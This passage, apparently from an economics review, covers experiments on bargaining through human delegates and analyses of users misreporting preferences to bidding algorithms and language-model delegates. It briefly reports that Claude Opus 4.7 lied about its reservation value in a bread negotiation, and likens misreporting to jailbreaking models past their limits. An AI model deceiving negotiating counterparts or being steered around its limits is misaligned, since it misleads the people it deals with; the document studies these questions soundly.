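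Evidence from actual disputes is less encouraging. Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl (2013), in *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, studied wage disputes in New Jersey that went to final-offer arbitration, where the arbitrator has to pick one side's last offer. Each side had a strong incentive to hire a lawyer, but the two sides were jointly worse off when both did, which made hiring a lawyer the aggressive move in a prisoner's dilemma. Ashenfelter and colleagues report similar evidence from disputes over dismissals, court cases in Pittsburgh and child custody in California. These results are compatible with Gilson and Mnookin, who argue only that lawyers *can* help when clients can identify the cooperative ones and respond to the other side's choice. The findings suggest that many ordinary disputes don't meet those conditions.

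## Experiments with human delegates

Schotter et al. found that inefficiency rose when agents bargained in place of principals. This result is the main laboratory evidence that delegation destroys value, and they link the result to the theory of commitment and preference distortion.

But several things change at once when a delegate bargains for a principal. The delegate may have a contract that rewards something other than the principal's gain, and may have orders that he can't depart from. He is also a different person, with less reason to care how the talks end. To find out whether commitment is responsible, an experimenter has to vary who bargains separately from whether that person can make a binding commitment beforehand.

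Suppose, purely as an illustration, that such an experiment produced these failure rates:

| | No binding commitment | Binding commitment |
|---|---|---|
| **Principals bargain** | 5% | 15% |
| **Delegates bargain** | 10% | 30% |

Failures are 25 percentage points more common with committed delegates than with uncommitted principals. Commitment alone accounts for 10 of those points and delegation alone for 5. The other 10 appear only when the two are combined, which is consistent with people finding it easier to be stubborn with somebody else's money.

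### Ultimatum offers through a delegate

Fershtman and Gneezy were more interested in how the money is divided. They used the ultimatum game, where money is wasted only if the responder refuses the offer.

Güth and Kocher (2013) report in *More than thirty years of ultimatum bargaining experiments* that, without delegates, the usual offers of around 40–50% earn proposers the most. Responders refuse lower offers more often, and acceptance quickly approaches zero below 20%. A proposer who plays in person is therefore already doing about as well as she can, so a delegate can help her only by changing what the responder will accept.

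In Fershtman and Gneezy's experiment, delegates did change this. The table compares their results with what theory predicts for players who care only about money.

| Who uses a delegate | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | No gain, because she already gets almost everything | Her share rises |
| Responder, with a visible contract | His share rises, because the delegate can credibly refuse low offers | The delegate gives him a strategic advantage |
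| Responder, with a hidden contract | No change, or a gain if the proposer expects a tough contract | His share falls |

The proposer's share rose whether using a delegate was required or optional. Fershtman and Gneezy point out that commitment can't be the reason, because it helps someone who has to respond to an offer, whereas the proposer moves first and her offer is already final. They conclude that people also have a motive for delegating other than the commitment motive Schelling described.

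Responders whose delegates had hidden contracts did worse than Katz's argument would suggest. If a contract that nobody can see has no effect, these responders should have done as well as they would alone. But proposers thought that a delegate with a hidden contract would be more willing than the responder to accept a tough offer, so they made tougher offers.

In the running example, suppose the buyer would refuse any price above 76 out of resentment. He sends a broker who, as far as the seller knows, earns a small fee on any purchase. The broker has no pride at stake and loses his fee if he walks away, so the seller might reasonably expect him to accept a higher price and try asking for 85. Koçkesen and Ok's theory depends on the seller drawing the opposite conclusion, that a buyer who pays for a delegate must have ordered him to be tough.

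Fershtman and Gneezy's design makes delegation look more profitable than it usually is. As *Lying about Delegation* notes, the experimenters paid the delegates with extra money, not out of the amount the players were dividing. This made sense for a study of how different contracts work, but outside the laboratory somebody has to pay the delegate. If a delegate lets the seller cut her offer from 40% to 35% of the 60, she gains 3, so she should hire him only if he costs less than that.

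### Shared blame

*Delegated Trust* (Fershtman, 2007) gives two possible explanations for why people would accept a worse offer from a delegate. The responder may be less angry with the proposer because a third party made the offer. Or he may be just as angry but reluctant to punish her, because refusing would also hurt the delegate.

Suppose the seller asks for 85, which leaves the buyer with 15. He would pay up to 20 for the satisfaction of denying her such a large gain, so he refuses. Now suppose a broker makes the same demand. If the buyer partly blames the broker, the satisfaction of punishing the seller might be worth only 12 to him, so he accepts. He would also accept if he still blamed the seller fully but felt guilty about costing the broker his fee, and that guilt lowered the value of refusing by 8, from 20 to 12.

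An experimenter could separate the two explanations by paying the broker whether or not the item sells. The buyer could then refuse without reducing the broker's pay, so any remaining increase in acceptance would have to come from misplaced or divided blame.

Studies of the dictator game suggest that delegation divides blame. In this game one person decides how to split the money and the other can't refuse, but some versions let a participant spend money to punish a greedy dictator. *Lying about Delegation* cites experiments by Coffman, by Bartling and Fischbacher, and by Oexl and Grossman, which found that people punish the dictator less for an unkind decision if he delegated it. Coffman found this even when the dictator had practically forced the intermediary to be unfair, and the people punishing in his experiment were bystanders who had lost nothing. Concern for the intermediary is a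 less likely explanation here, since people can punish the dictator without taking anything from the intermediary.

In 1995, Blount found that people in the ultimatum game are more willing to accept unfair offers if they come from a disinterested party or a random device. Fershtman and Gneezy's result is more surprising, because their proposers paid delegates to make tough offers. Responders had good reason to think that the proposer wanted the low offer, yet proposers still did better than if they had made it themselves.

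In an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, also cited in *Lying about Delegation*, dictators delegated even though nobody could punish them. Hiring an agent apparently let them keep more money without feeling that they had been unfair. A seller could therefore delegate to ease her conscience and end up with a tougher bargain than she would have been willing to demand in person.

### Pretending to delegate

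If responders excuse a proposer who delegates, she might as well claim to have done so and make the low offer herself. Sutan and Vranceanu, who wrote *Lying about Delegation*, tested this on 255 participants at a business school in Dijon in the autumn of 2014. The players divided 200 units of experimental money. Unlike in Fershtman and Gneezy's design, the delegate's pay came out of this total. These were the possible divisions if the responder accepted, and everyone got nothing if he refused:

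| Who chooses the offer | Proposer | Delegate | Responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate makes a low offer | 140 | 30 | 30 |
| Delegate makes a high offer | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Proposer makes a high offer and admits it is hers | 120 | 0 | 80 |
| Proposer makes a low offer and blames the delegate | 160 | 10 | 30 |

The responder knew all the possible divisions but saw only the offer he received and the proposer's message about who had made it. The delegate earned more by making a low offer, so a proposer could plausibly blame the delegate for one.

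In a preliminary experiment with 24 people and no delegates, proposers could keep 170 and offer 30, or keep 120 and offer 80. They made the low offer 44% of the time, and responders accepted it 54% of the time. At that rate, a low offer earned about 92 on average, less than the 120 from a high offer, which responders were almost sure to accept. An accepted low offer is worth 160 to a proposer who blames a delegate, so a low offer earns more on average than an honest high offer if responders accept it more than 75% of the time.

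Sutan and Vranceanu found that proposers who lied about delegating earned more on average than proposers did when the rules prevented lying. Many delegates agreed to be scapegoats for a fee of 10, although 20% refused when they had the option. But many proposers admitted that they hadn't delegated, even though they could have earned more by lying.

Responders accepted low offers more readily when the rules allowed proposers to lie about delegating, which is harder to explain. If responders accept low offers because they blame the delegate, they should be less forgiving when they doubt that the delegate made the offer. Acceptance was highest when delegates could refuse to be scapegoats. This makes more sense, because refusals would prevent some false claims and make the remaining claims more believable.

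Giving proposers only two offers to choose from also affects how far the results apply. An offer of 30 is 15% of the total, which responders in an ordinary ultimatum game would nearly always refuse. Here they may have accepted it because they realised that the proposer couldn't have offered slightly more. In the main experiment, proposers couldn't make a low offer and admit that it was theirs, so estimating what they gained by blaming someone else requires comparing them with the 24 people in the preliminary experiment, who divided the money in different proportions.

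### Delegates with nothing at stake

The delegates in these ultimatum experiments had a financial incentive to get their principal a good deal. Fershtman's 2007 experiment removed that incentive. He used the trust game, which also creates a surplus that two people have to share, though they don't negotiate over it. One player has 100 points and can send any number of them to a second player, who starts with 20. The experimenter triples whatever the first player sends, and the second player decides how much to return.

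In most of the treatments, an agent decided how much to return and received 100 points whatever he decided. Some agents had no label, while others were described as the agent of one of the players, and in some groups that player notionally paid the agent's fee. The participants were economics undergraduates at Tel Aviv University. They didn't know who their partners were, and they earned one shekel for every five points.

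| Who decides how much to return | Groups | Average sent | Share returned | First player's final points | Second player's final points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The second player | 10 | 51.0 | 25% | 98.0 | 124.0 |
| Unlabelled agent | 15 | 64.0 | 56% | 148.5 | 99.5 |
| First player's agent, paid by that player | 25 | 52.5 | 43% | 126.0 | 98.9 |
| Second player's agent, paid by that player | 23 | 56.1 | 42% | 118.7 | 113.6 |

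The unlabelled agents returned more than twice as much as second players who played for themselves, and the first player ended up about 50 points better off. Both differences were statistically significant. First players also sent more on average, which would have increased the surplus, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

An agent working for the second player should have kept as much as possible for him, but surprisingly, there was no significant difference between what the two players' agents returned. When the fee didn't come from the players, the second player's agents returned 35% and the first player's agents 51%. This difference was in the expected direction, but it wasn't significant either.

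Fershtman describes the results as mainly negative, because he had expected the labels and the source of payment to matter more. Only ten pairs played without an agent, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Still, the experiment gives some reason to doubt that people will bargain hard for a principal just because they are called her agent. With fixed pay, the agents seem to have done what they thought was fair, at the second player's expense.

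### Delegates hired in a market

Fershtman and Gneezy's proposers gained from delegating, but a later ultimatum experiment had a different result. In *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market* (Choy, Hamman and colleagues, 2015), proposers could hire agents who competed for the work. When proposers had to use an agent, the offers were significantly higher than those that proposers made for themselves. Choy and colleagues say that this contradicts several earlier studies, and suggest that the results differ because responders had the power to refuse and the contracts between principals and agents were different.

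Hamman and Weber, who also worked on this experiment, had earlier studied the dictator game, in which the recipient cannot refuse. An agent in that game can keep as much as possible for his principal without risk. In an ultimatum game, the recipient can refuse, so the same greed may leave the agent and his principal with nothing.

How much the delegate worries about this depends on his contract. Suppose the seller's delegate can make one demand in the running example, and the buyer is more likely to refuse a higher price. The last three columns show what the delegate expects to earn under different contracts.

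| Price asked | Chance the buyer accepts | Seller's expected gain before paying the delegate | Fee of 3 for any sale | 10% of the seller's gain | 20% of the price above 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 100% | 30.0 | **3.00** | 3.00 | 0 |
| 76 | 95% | 34.2 | 2.85 | **3.42** | 1.14 |
| 85 | 60% | 27.0 | 1.80 | 2.70 | **1.80** |

The same delegate would make a soft, faithful or aggressive offer depending only on how the seller pays him. Before she pays him, her expected gain is highest at an asking price of 76. A delegate who earns a flat fee for any sale asks for 70, because he gets nothing from a higher price and doesn't want to risk his fee. One who earns a percentage of her gain asks for 76, as she would. One who earns a percentage only of the amount above 70 asks for 85, even though this lowers her expected gain.

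This is one way that Choy and colleagues and Fershtman and Gneezy could both be right, but competition might also affect agents differently, for example by making them anxious to avoid a refusal that would hurt their chances of being rehired. A higher offer isn't necessarily bad for the proposer. If responders often refuse the offers she makes in person, a more cautious delegate could increase her average earnings. Whether Choy's proposers lost by delegating therefore depends on both the size of the offers and how often responders accepted them.

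Another limitation is that participants had to use an agent. A seller who expects an agent to be too soft can normally bargain for herself. Results from people who had no choice can show how delegation changes an offer, but not how often people would choose to delegate and then regret it.

### Agents in property sales

Ultimatum games leave out most of what people do when they haggle. *The Effects of Agents and Mediators on Negotiation Outcomes* (Bazerman, Neale and colleagues, 1992) compared negotiations over the price of a property with no intermediary, with an agent, and with a mediator, a third party who helps the two sides reach agreement. With an agent, the selling price was higher and the talks were more likely to end without a deal. A mediator had no effect on the price.

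The mediator treatment is a useful control. If the presence of a third person alone raised prices, a mediator should have raised them too. The difference suggests that the agent's role or incentives raised prices.

A seller who hires an agent can get a higher price and still end up worse off. For example, suppose a homeowner wants at least £200,000 after any commission, and a buyer would pay up to £230,000. If they bargain directly and settle at the midpoint, the price is £215,000. If the owner hires an agent for 6% of the price, she needs a price of about £212,800 to be left with £200,000, so the midpoint rises to about £221,400. The agent takes £13,300 and she keeps £208,100, which is £6,900 less than if she had sold the house herself, even though the price is £6,400 higher.

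In this example the agent has no special skill and isn't any tougher than the owner. The price rises only because his commission has to come from somewhere, and the buyer ends up paying for about half of it. (A good agent could still be worth the money if he found a buyer who would pay more.)

The commission can also cause an impasse. If the buyer's limit were £210,000, the owner and buyer could agree on any price from £200,000 to £210,000 without an agent. With a 6% commission, the owner would receive at most £197,400, so no price would suit both. The agent could make a sale possible by cutting his commission to less than about 4.8%.

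In a further study, Bazerman and colleagues found that agents' commissions were a lower percentage of the price when the range of possible agreements was smaller. Agents seem to give up some of their pay when there is less to share, as expected if the commission is part of the negotiation. This should prevent some impasses, but an agent who doesn't know both parties' limits may not realise that he needs to make a concession.

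Information about those limits can also change the outcome. *Agents as information brokers* (Valley, Blount and colleagues, 1992) looks at how disclosing information affects the deals that parties negotiate through agents. An agent on commission has a reason to pass on anything that speeds up a sale. If the owner tells him that she would accept £200,000 and he tells the buyer, the buyer may offer little more. But if she doesn't tell him, he can't know when cutting his commission would save the deal.

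### More than one issue

An experiment with several issues can detect agreements that waste value, as well as failures to agree. Lingo, Fisher and McGinn (2012), in *Negotiation Processes As Sources of (And Solutions To) Interorganizational Conflict*, set up negotiations between a town council and a logging company over five issues:

- On one issue, both sides wanted the same option.
- On another, one side's gain was the other's loss.
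- Two issues allowed a trade, because each side cared much more about a different one.
- On the last issue, the best joint result was an option that wasn't either side's favourite.

A pair could therefore reach an agreement but miss much of the available gains, for example by splitting the difference on the two issues they should have traded.

The 108 participants, recruited through advertisements at universities, took part in 34 face-to-face negotiations. Nine were between individual principals, 15 between agents who each represented a group of three, and 10 between teams of three. Everyone first prepared for 15 minutes in a group of three, so that agents and teams wouldn't have an advantage over principals. They then negotiated for up to 30 minutes, and their pay depended on the result.

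Lingo and colleagues concluded that the form of representation affected both how the parties talked and what they achieved. Their review of earlier work helps explain why agents might find it hard to agree. An agent has to get on with the person he is negotiating with while convincing the people he represents that he is on their side. Earlier studies found that agents use threats and pressure to show this loyalty. Elected representatives face the same problem in Cai's theoretical model, where they delay agreement to impress voters.

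However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of delegation, because Lingo and colleagues also changed the instructions, the preparation and the way they calculated pay. Any of these could have affected the results, and nine negotiations between principals are too few to measure a difference in failure rates with much precision.

### Where the results conflict

Schotter et al. and Bazerman and colleagues agree that negotiations through agents are less efficient or fail more often. In Fershtman and Gneezy's experiment, however, responders were more willing to accept tough offers when the proposer used a delegate, so a delegate would make failure less likely for a given offer.

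The form of the negotiation could account for this. A responder in an ultimatum game has a finished offer and knows how much he would lose by refusing, so he needs only a small excuse to accept it, even if he resents it. When two people haggle without knowing each other's limits, they can miss a possible deal even if neither resents the other, because one holds out too long or a commission uses up the gains. In that case, blaming the delegate for a high price doesn't help the buyer find out that a lower one was available.

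The outcome also depends on whether both sides delegate. Fershtman and Gneezy gave a delegate to either the proposer or the responder, whereas Schotter et al. studied bargaining between agents for both principals. In the game with tough and honest delegates, a single tough delegate only shifts money from one principal to the other, but two can make a deal impossible.

The findings on division conflict more directly, because Fershtman and Gneezy studied ultimatum offers, as did Choy and colleagues. Differences in the delegates' pay are the most convincing explanation. Fershtman's trust game gives it some support, since agents on fixed pay were generous with their principals' money. These experiments don't show that delegates are naturally tougher or softer than principals.

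A better test would vary only the delegate's contract. If pay explains the conflict, moving delegates from a flat fee to a share of the price above 70 should change their offers from soft to tough. If responders also excuse a proposer who delegates, they should accept the same low offer more often from a delegate than from the proposer herself, whichever contract the delegate has.

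## Misreporting one's preferences to one's own algorithm

A seller can make a human delegate tougher by changing how she pays him. She usually can't change how an algorithm bargains, because its provider has already decided that, but she can choose what to tell it. If her item is worth 40 to her and she tells a bargaining program that it is worth 90, the program will hold out like a delegate who values the item at 90. Crawford and Varian analysed false reports to a rule that serves both parties, whereas this seller makes a false report to her own delegate. That seems pointless, since the program is designed to get her the best result it can.

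Online advertisers already have to decide what to tell their algorithms. In *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions*, Kumar, Schneider and Sivan (2024) describe how an advertiser enters a few figures, such as the value of a click, and an algorithm then bids for her in possibly millions of auctions. The platform that sells the advertising space often provides the algorithm.

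### A second game between the users

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, model the situation in these steps:

1. Each user enters figures about her preferences into her own algorithm. The figures can be false.
2. The algorithms play the same game against each other many times, and each one observes what the others did in earlier rounds.
3. Each algorithm tries to maximize its user's payoff according to the figures she entered.
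4. Each user gets her average payoff over all the rounds, measured by her true preferences.

The users' reports determine how the algorithms behave in the long run. The users are therefore playing their own game, which Kolumbus and Nisan call the meta-game, in which their only move is to choose what to report.

The algorithms in this model minimize regret. An algorithm's regret is the most it could have earned by repeating one action every round, given the moves the others made, minus what it did earn. If it earned 300 over 100 rounds, and the best fixed action, bidding 50 every time, would have earned 340, its regret is 40, or 0.4 per round. An algorithm is regret-minimizing if its regret per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. One common method, multiplicative weights, gives every action a weight, raises the weights of actions that would have done well, and picks each action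 with probability proportional to its weight.

This calculation takes the other players' moves as given, but they would have reacted if the algorithm had moved differently, and a user can exploit those reactions.

Kolumbus and Nisan give the example of two firms whose algorithms choose how much to produce. The price is 1 minus total output, and each unit costs 1/2. With honest reports, each firm earns 1/36. If one firm tells its algorithm that a unit costs only 3/8, it earns 1/32. But the equilibrium is for both to report 2/5, and then each earns only 1/50. Scaled up to the duopoly used earlier, the results are:

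| Unit costs the firms report | Output of each firm | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 40 (both true) | 20 and 20 | 400 and 400 |
| 25 and 40 | 30 and 15 | 450 and 225 |
| 28 and 28 | 24 and 24 | 288 and 288 |

An algorithm told that its firm's cost is 25 produces too much, given the firm's true cost. If the rival kept producing 20, the lying firm would produce 27.5 and earn about 344 instead of 400. But the rival's algorithm earns more by cutting back when the other firm produces more, so the lying firm ends up producing 30 and the rival 15.

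Fershtman and Judd's pay schemes led to the same profits, but only if the rival could see the schemes. A false report works even if nobody else sees it, because the rival's algorithm only has to observe high output each round and adjust. A human rival who suspected a lie might keep producing 20 to make it unprofitable, but regret-minimizing algorithms don't punish each other this way.

### When lying pays

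A user gains from a false report when she would benefit from committing to an action that her algorithm wouldn't otherwise choose. Kolumbus and Nisan prove this for games in which one player has a dominant strategy, an action that is best whatever the other player does. That player gains by lying to her algorithm if she could do better by visibly committing to an action before the other player moved, and if she can misreport freely enough.

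In one example, such a player earns 2 by reporting honestly. She can raise this to almost 3.5 by exaggerating what another action is worth to her. If the other player also misreports, they earn almost 3 and 4, and both do better than if they had both been honest.

When both users lie, they therefore do better in this game and worse in the duopoly. In a third type of game, similar to matching pennies, lying by both makes no difference. One player earns 1/5 when both are honest and 1/3 if she alone reports a particular false value, but she earns 1/5 again when both users choose their best lies.

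Honesty is rarely an equilibrium in the duopoly. This happens only if one firm would produce nothing anyway, or if both firms have a true cost of zero and so can't report a lower one. A firm with much lower costs than its rival can even gain in equilibrium by reporting a cost so low that the rival's algorithm stops producing.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so a person bidding for herself can do no better than to bid her true value. Kolumbus and Nisan's *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021) shows that she can gain by misreporting her value when algorithms do the bidding. If both users report honestly, a user with a value of 0.4 always loses to a rival with a value of 0.5. If she claims a value of 1, her algorithm almost always wins and pays only about 0.27 on average, so she gains about 0.13 per auction. The price is low because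 the rival's algorithm loses whatever it bids, so bids close to 0.5 do no better for it than lower ones. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid, people normally bid less than their value, but users with bidding algorithms do best by reporting their true values to them.

That first-price result assumes that each user's value stays the same. Kumar and colleagues explain that when values vary from one auction to the next, a user can gain by misreporting to any algorithm in a large class that includes multiplicative weights. They designed a bidding algorithm that nearly removes this incentive. Over *T* auctions, the most a user can gain by lying to it grows no faster than the square root of *T*. If the number of auctions rises a hundredfold, the limit on her total gain rises only tenfold, so the limit per auction falls by 90%.

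### What a lie is worth

In the preprint *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, Dube (2026) proves that the most a user can gain by misreporting preferences to a delegate equals the delegate's within-range regret. The delegate's range is the set of actions it would take across all possible reports. Its within-range regret is the user's payoff from the best action in that range minus the payoff from the action it takes after an honest report.

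The user can influence the delegate only through her report, and every action in the delegate's range results from some report. Choosing the best report is therefore the same as choosing the best action in that range.

In the running example, suppose the buyer will accept any price up to 100. The seller's gain from lying depends on how her delegate uses her report:

| How the delegate uses the report | Seller's gain if honest | Her gain from the best report | Within-range regret |
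|---|---|---|---|
| Splits the reported surplus equally | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Splits it equally, but accepts no report above 80 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Already gets the best price it can reach, 100 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Ignores the report and always sells at 70 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The delegate that splits the surplus follows the midpoint rule used earlier, so the seller gets a price of 100 by reporting 100. She gains nothing by lying to the delegate that would get her 100 even if she reported truthfully.

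The last row shows why within-range regret shouldn't be used to judge how good a delegate is. This delegate costs the seller 30 compared with the best possible price, yet lying to it wouldn't help her. Dube therefore distinguishes within-range regret from the delegate's shortfall against the best of all possible actions, including those that no report can produce. Within-range regret was smaller than this shortfall in 58% of 60,000 randomly generated games.

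Whether a user should report her value honestly depends on the delegate as well as the auction rules. Dube considers a delegate that bids whatever value the user reports. With this delegate, the user should be honest in a second-price auction and understate her value in a first-price auction, the reverse of the result for Kolumbus and Nisan's learning algorithms. Dube acknowledges that the formula generalizes and renames their finding. The formula is mainly useful for distinguishing two questions that are easy to confuse, whether a delegate performs well and whether its user should be honest with it.

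### Limits on what a delegate may do

Providers often restrict their delegates, for example by capping bids. According to Dube, such a limit can't have all three of these properties at once:

- It binds, meaning that an honest report no longer leads to the user's best outcome.
- Honest reporting remains optimal.
- The user's best outcome remains reachable through some report.

Suppose a buyer values an item at 100 and bids in a first-price auction against one rival, whose bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Her best bid is 50, which wins half the time and gains her 50 when it does, for an expected gain of 25. Without a limit, her delegate bids half the value she reports.

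| Limit on the bid | Bid after an honest report | Does the limit bind? | Is honesty optimal? | Can she still get a bid of 50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the reported value | 40 | Yes | No | Yes, by reporting 125 |
| 40, whatever she reports | 40 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 60% of the reported value | 50 | No | Yes | Yes |

In Dube's example, a cap limits the buyer's bid to 40% of the value she reports. She wants to bid half her true value, so she reports 1.25 times her true value, which makes the cap equal to the bid she wants.

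Dube calls this a trilemma, though it follows almost directly from the definitions. If the best outcome is still reachable and no lie can improve on honesty, then honesty must already produce the best outcome, so the limit isn't binding. This argument assumes that only one action is best. Dube also shows that a binding limit causes a minimum loss, which a designer can move around but not remove. In the example, a bid of 40 earns 24 instead of 25. An honest buyer loses that 1 under the 40% cap while a liar gets it back, but every buyer loses it under the fixed cap.

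The user's incentive to lie also depends on where the provider applies the limit. If the delegate picks the best action the limit allows, the user has no reason to lie. But if the provider alters the delegate's choice afterwards, a false report may get around the limit. Dube suggests that this helps explain why people try to "jailbreak" language models by wording requests to evade their safety training.

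But "best" here means best for the user, and a rule against inventing rival offers is meant to prevent a seller from achieving some profitable outcomes. A provider who wants to protect the buyer should be happy to give up the third property, so the trilemma is no objection to such a rule.

### A test on language models

In July 2026 Dube tested the prediction on 25 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. Each model bid for a client in a first-price auction against one competitor, whose bid was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300. Dube instructed the models to maximize the client's expected gain and tried 25 reported values for each model, from 50 to 650.

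The experimenter imposed the limit, which was unrelated to the models' safety training. Dube's software left bids up to 40 unchanged and kept only 40% of any amount above 40. The models had no information about this limit.

For a client with a true value of 200, the best bid is 100. When the client reported this value honestly, most models bid 100, but the cap cut the bid to 64, which lowered the client's expected gain from 33.3 to 29.0. When the client reported 375, the model bid about 188, and the cap reduced this to about 99.

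The client could gain by lying to every model. The gain, averaged over true values from 100 to 300, ranged from 2.2 to 5.8 across models, and the best report was 1.2 to 1.8 times the true value. Seventeen models always bid half the reported value, up to a maximum of 300, so their results were identical. With these models, the client's gain rose from 0.12 at a true value of 100 to 14.40 at 300. The incentive to exaggerate remained when Dube narrowed the competitor's range or switched to a second-price auction.

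Dube also changed how the limit worked:

| Limit | Models | Average gain from the best lie |
|---|---|---|
| Software reduces the bid afterwards | 25 | 2.2 to 5.8 |
| Model chooses from a menu of four allowed bids | 5 | 0 for four models, 9.4 for GPT-4o |
| Model gets the formula for the cap and adjusts its own bid | 5 | About 0 for two models, 9.0 to 14.1 for three |
| No bid above 40 | 25 | 0 |

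The menu offered a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the reported value. GPT-4o usually chose three-quarters, which was too high, so its client would have gained by understating the value. Three models also did worse when they knew the formula than when they didn't, because they overcorrected for it. Telling a model about a limit therefore removes the incentive to lie only if the model can do the arithmetic.

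With the fixed cap of 40, clients gained nothing by lying, but they lost an average of 16.2 compared with having no cap. Honest clients lost much less under the softer cap, so a limit that makes honesty optimal isn't necessarily better for honest users.

The positive results reveal less about language models than the number of models suggests, because once a model bids half the reported value and the software then cuts the bid, the gain from lying follows from arithmetic. The test does show that current models act on a false value much as they would on a true one, at least in a simple auction where the value is a single number. It doesn't show that the models' own safety training creates the same incentive to lie. Dube lists measuring that, and extending the analysis to bargaining, as open problems.

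### When the other side responds

Dube's formula assumes that the delegate is fixed and the other participants are honest. The second assumption matters in the duopoly. If the rival's output is fixed at 20, a firm's best output is also 20, which an honest report produces, so within-range regret appears to be zero. Yet reporting a cost of 25 raises the firm's profit by 50, because the rival cuts back. The formula can still apply if an "action" means a strategy over many rounds, including its effect on the rival, but measuring the regret then requires predicting how the rival will adapt.

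Rivals' adjustments can even make it profitable to understate a budget. In an example from Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth's *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (2023), two advertisers compete for four slots. In one equilibrium, an advertiser who truthfully reports a budget of 20 wins two slots worth 42.1 to her. If she reports only 10, she wins three slots worth 72.1 and spends 10. After the algorithms readjust, her algorithm bids more than before and her rival's bids less, because a second slot would now cost slightly more than the rival's budget allows. Alimohammadi and colleagues find that the incentive to misreport is weak when competition is intense for every slot.

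The gain of 30 in the running example is also fragile, because it depends on the buyer acting on his true limit and on the seller knowing that limit. If the buyer exaggerates to his own program as well, the two programs may fail to agree, as two tough delegates do.

Uncertainty about the buyer's limit is alone enough to greatly reduce the value of a seller's lie. Suppose the limit is equally likely to be anything from 40 to 100, and the seller's delegate splits the reported surplus equally. An honest report of 40 always produces a sale, with an average gain of 15. The seller's best report is now 60, which raises her average gain to 20 but prevents a third of sales. Within-range regret is therefore 5 instead of 30. The lost sales also destroy 3.3 of the average surplus of 30, whereas a seller who knew the buyer's limit could take the whole surplus.

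A limit that looks harmless to each user can hurt everyone once their choices interact. In another of Dube's examples, two users each gain 4 if both delegates choose a cooperative action. A delegate that cooperates alone gains nothing, and the safe action always earns 3. A user who expects the other delegate to cooperate half the time should play safe, so she loses nothing from a rule against the cooperative action. But the rule prevents the outcome in which both users gain 4.

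Real delegates may not stay fixed either. A provider can update a model without telling anyone, and a report that worked last month may then backfire. Dube proposes remeasuring within-range regret whenever a model's behaviour has drifted far enough.

A model might also exaggerate on its own. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of honesty in bargaining between language models, includes a negotiation over a loaf of bread in which Claude Opus 4.7 lied about its reservation value. If a seller whose minimum is 40 tells the model it is 60, and the model then exaggerates further, she may lose a sale she wanted.

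### Finding a profitable lie

A user who could profit from lying still has to work out what to report. In Dube's test, a client with a true value of 200 gained most by reporting about 375. Reporting more than 560 left the client worse off than reporting honestly, because the bid was too high even after the cap. A user who knows that exaggeration helps, but not by how much, could easily go too far. Computing the best report exactly can be infeasible when there are very many possible reports. Sampling gives an estimate, but it is easier for a platform with plenty of data than for somebody selling one house.

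People make mistakes even in simpler settings. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) notes that laboratory subjects systematically depart from truthful bidding in second-price auctions, even though they can't do better than bid their true value. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) describes groups of five people who competed in simulated advertising auctions for 25 minutes. They did not settle into truthful bidding, even when the rules made honesty optimal and they knew exactly what a click was worth to them. These people were bidding for themselves, so the experiments don't measure how users report to algorithms, but they suggest that some users would misreport when honesty is best and others would fail to notice when misreporting would benefit them.

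Some users can't give their algorithm a fully honest report of their preferences. *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World* (2023) models advertisers who can give their algorithms only simple constraints, such as a budget and a maximum bid, which may not be enough to express what they want. For example, an advertiser who would spend more in a good week can't convey that with a single budget.

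A user bargaining through a language model can tell it almost anything. She could claim her item is worth 90, say she is in no hurry, or order the model never to go below 85. To choose among these, she would have to know how much, if at all, each would change the deal.

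## How far a principal's instructions carry through a model

Instruction pass-through is how much a change in a principal's instructions changes the bargain her delegate reaches. A seller who tells her model to be tough, for example, may still get the same price. Strategic delegation to a model depends on pass-through, because an order to be stubborn can distort the bargain only if it makes the model bargain differently. Unlike within-range regret, pass-through measures how far the outcome moves, whether or not the user benefits.

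### Partial obedience

In the running example, suppose the seller tells her model that the item is worth 40 to her but orders it to bargain as if it were worth 90. If the model obeys fully, the price is 95. If it moves only a fifth of the way from 40 to 90, it acts on a value of 50 and the price is 75. She could exaggerate the order, but she would have to name 290 for the model to act on 90, and it might disregard such an order.

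Weak pass-through can help the two principals jointly. If the buyer also orders his model to bargain as if the item were worth only 50 to him, two fully obedient delegates can't agree. If each delegate instead moves only a fifth of the way toward its ordered value, the seller's acts on a value of 50 and the buyer's on 90, and they trade at 70, the same price as in direct bargaining. A sale remains possible as long as neither model moves more than 60% of the way.

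But a model that discounts strategic orders may discount sincere ones too. Suppose the seller is so attached to the item that she would rather keep it than sell it for less than 90. If the model treats her order as posturing and sells for 75, she loses 15 by her own valuation.

An instruction about style, such as "be aggressive", doesn't specify a number, so an experimenter has to measure its pass-through by comparing average results under different wordings, with the same model, item and opponent. If sellers pick the wording themselves, the comparison can be misleading, because those who ask for aggression may also own better things or be less keen to sell.

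### A market run by Claude

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a classified market in which Claude, the company's AI model, bought and sold belongings for 69 employees. In December 2025, each employee spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted it to negotiate. Anthropic turned each person's answers into a prompt for their delegate and gave everyone a budget of $100. The delegates posted listings and haggled in ordinary language for a week, and the employees couldn't intervene.

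Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every delegate used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, meaning that people handed over the goods afterwards. The delegates there made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

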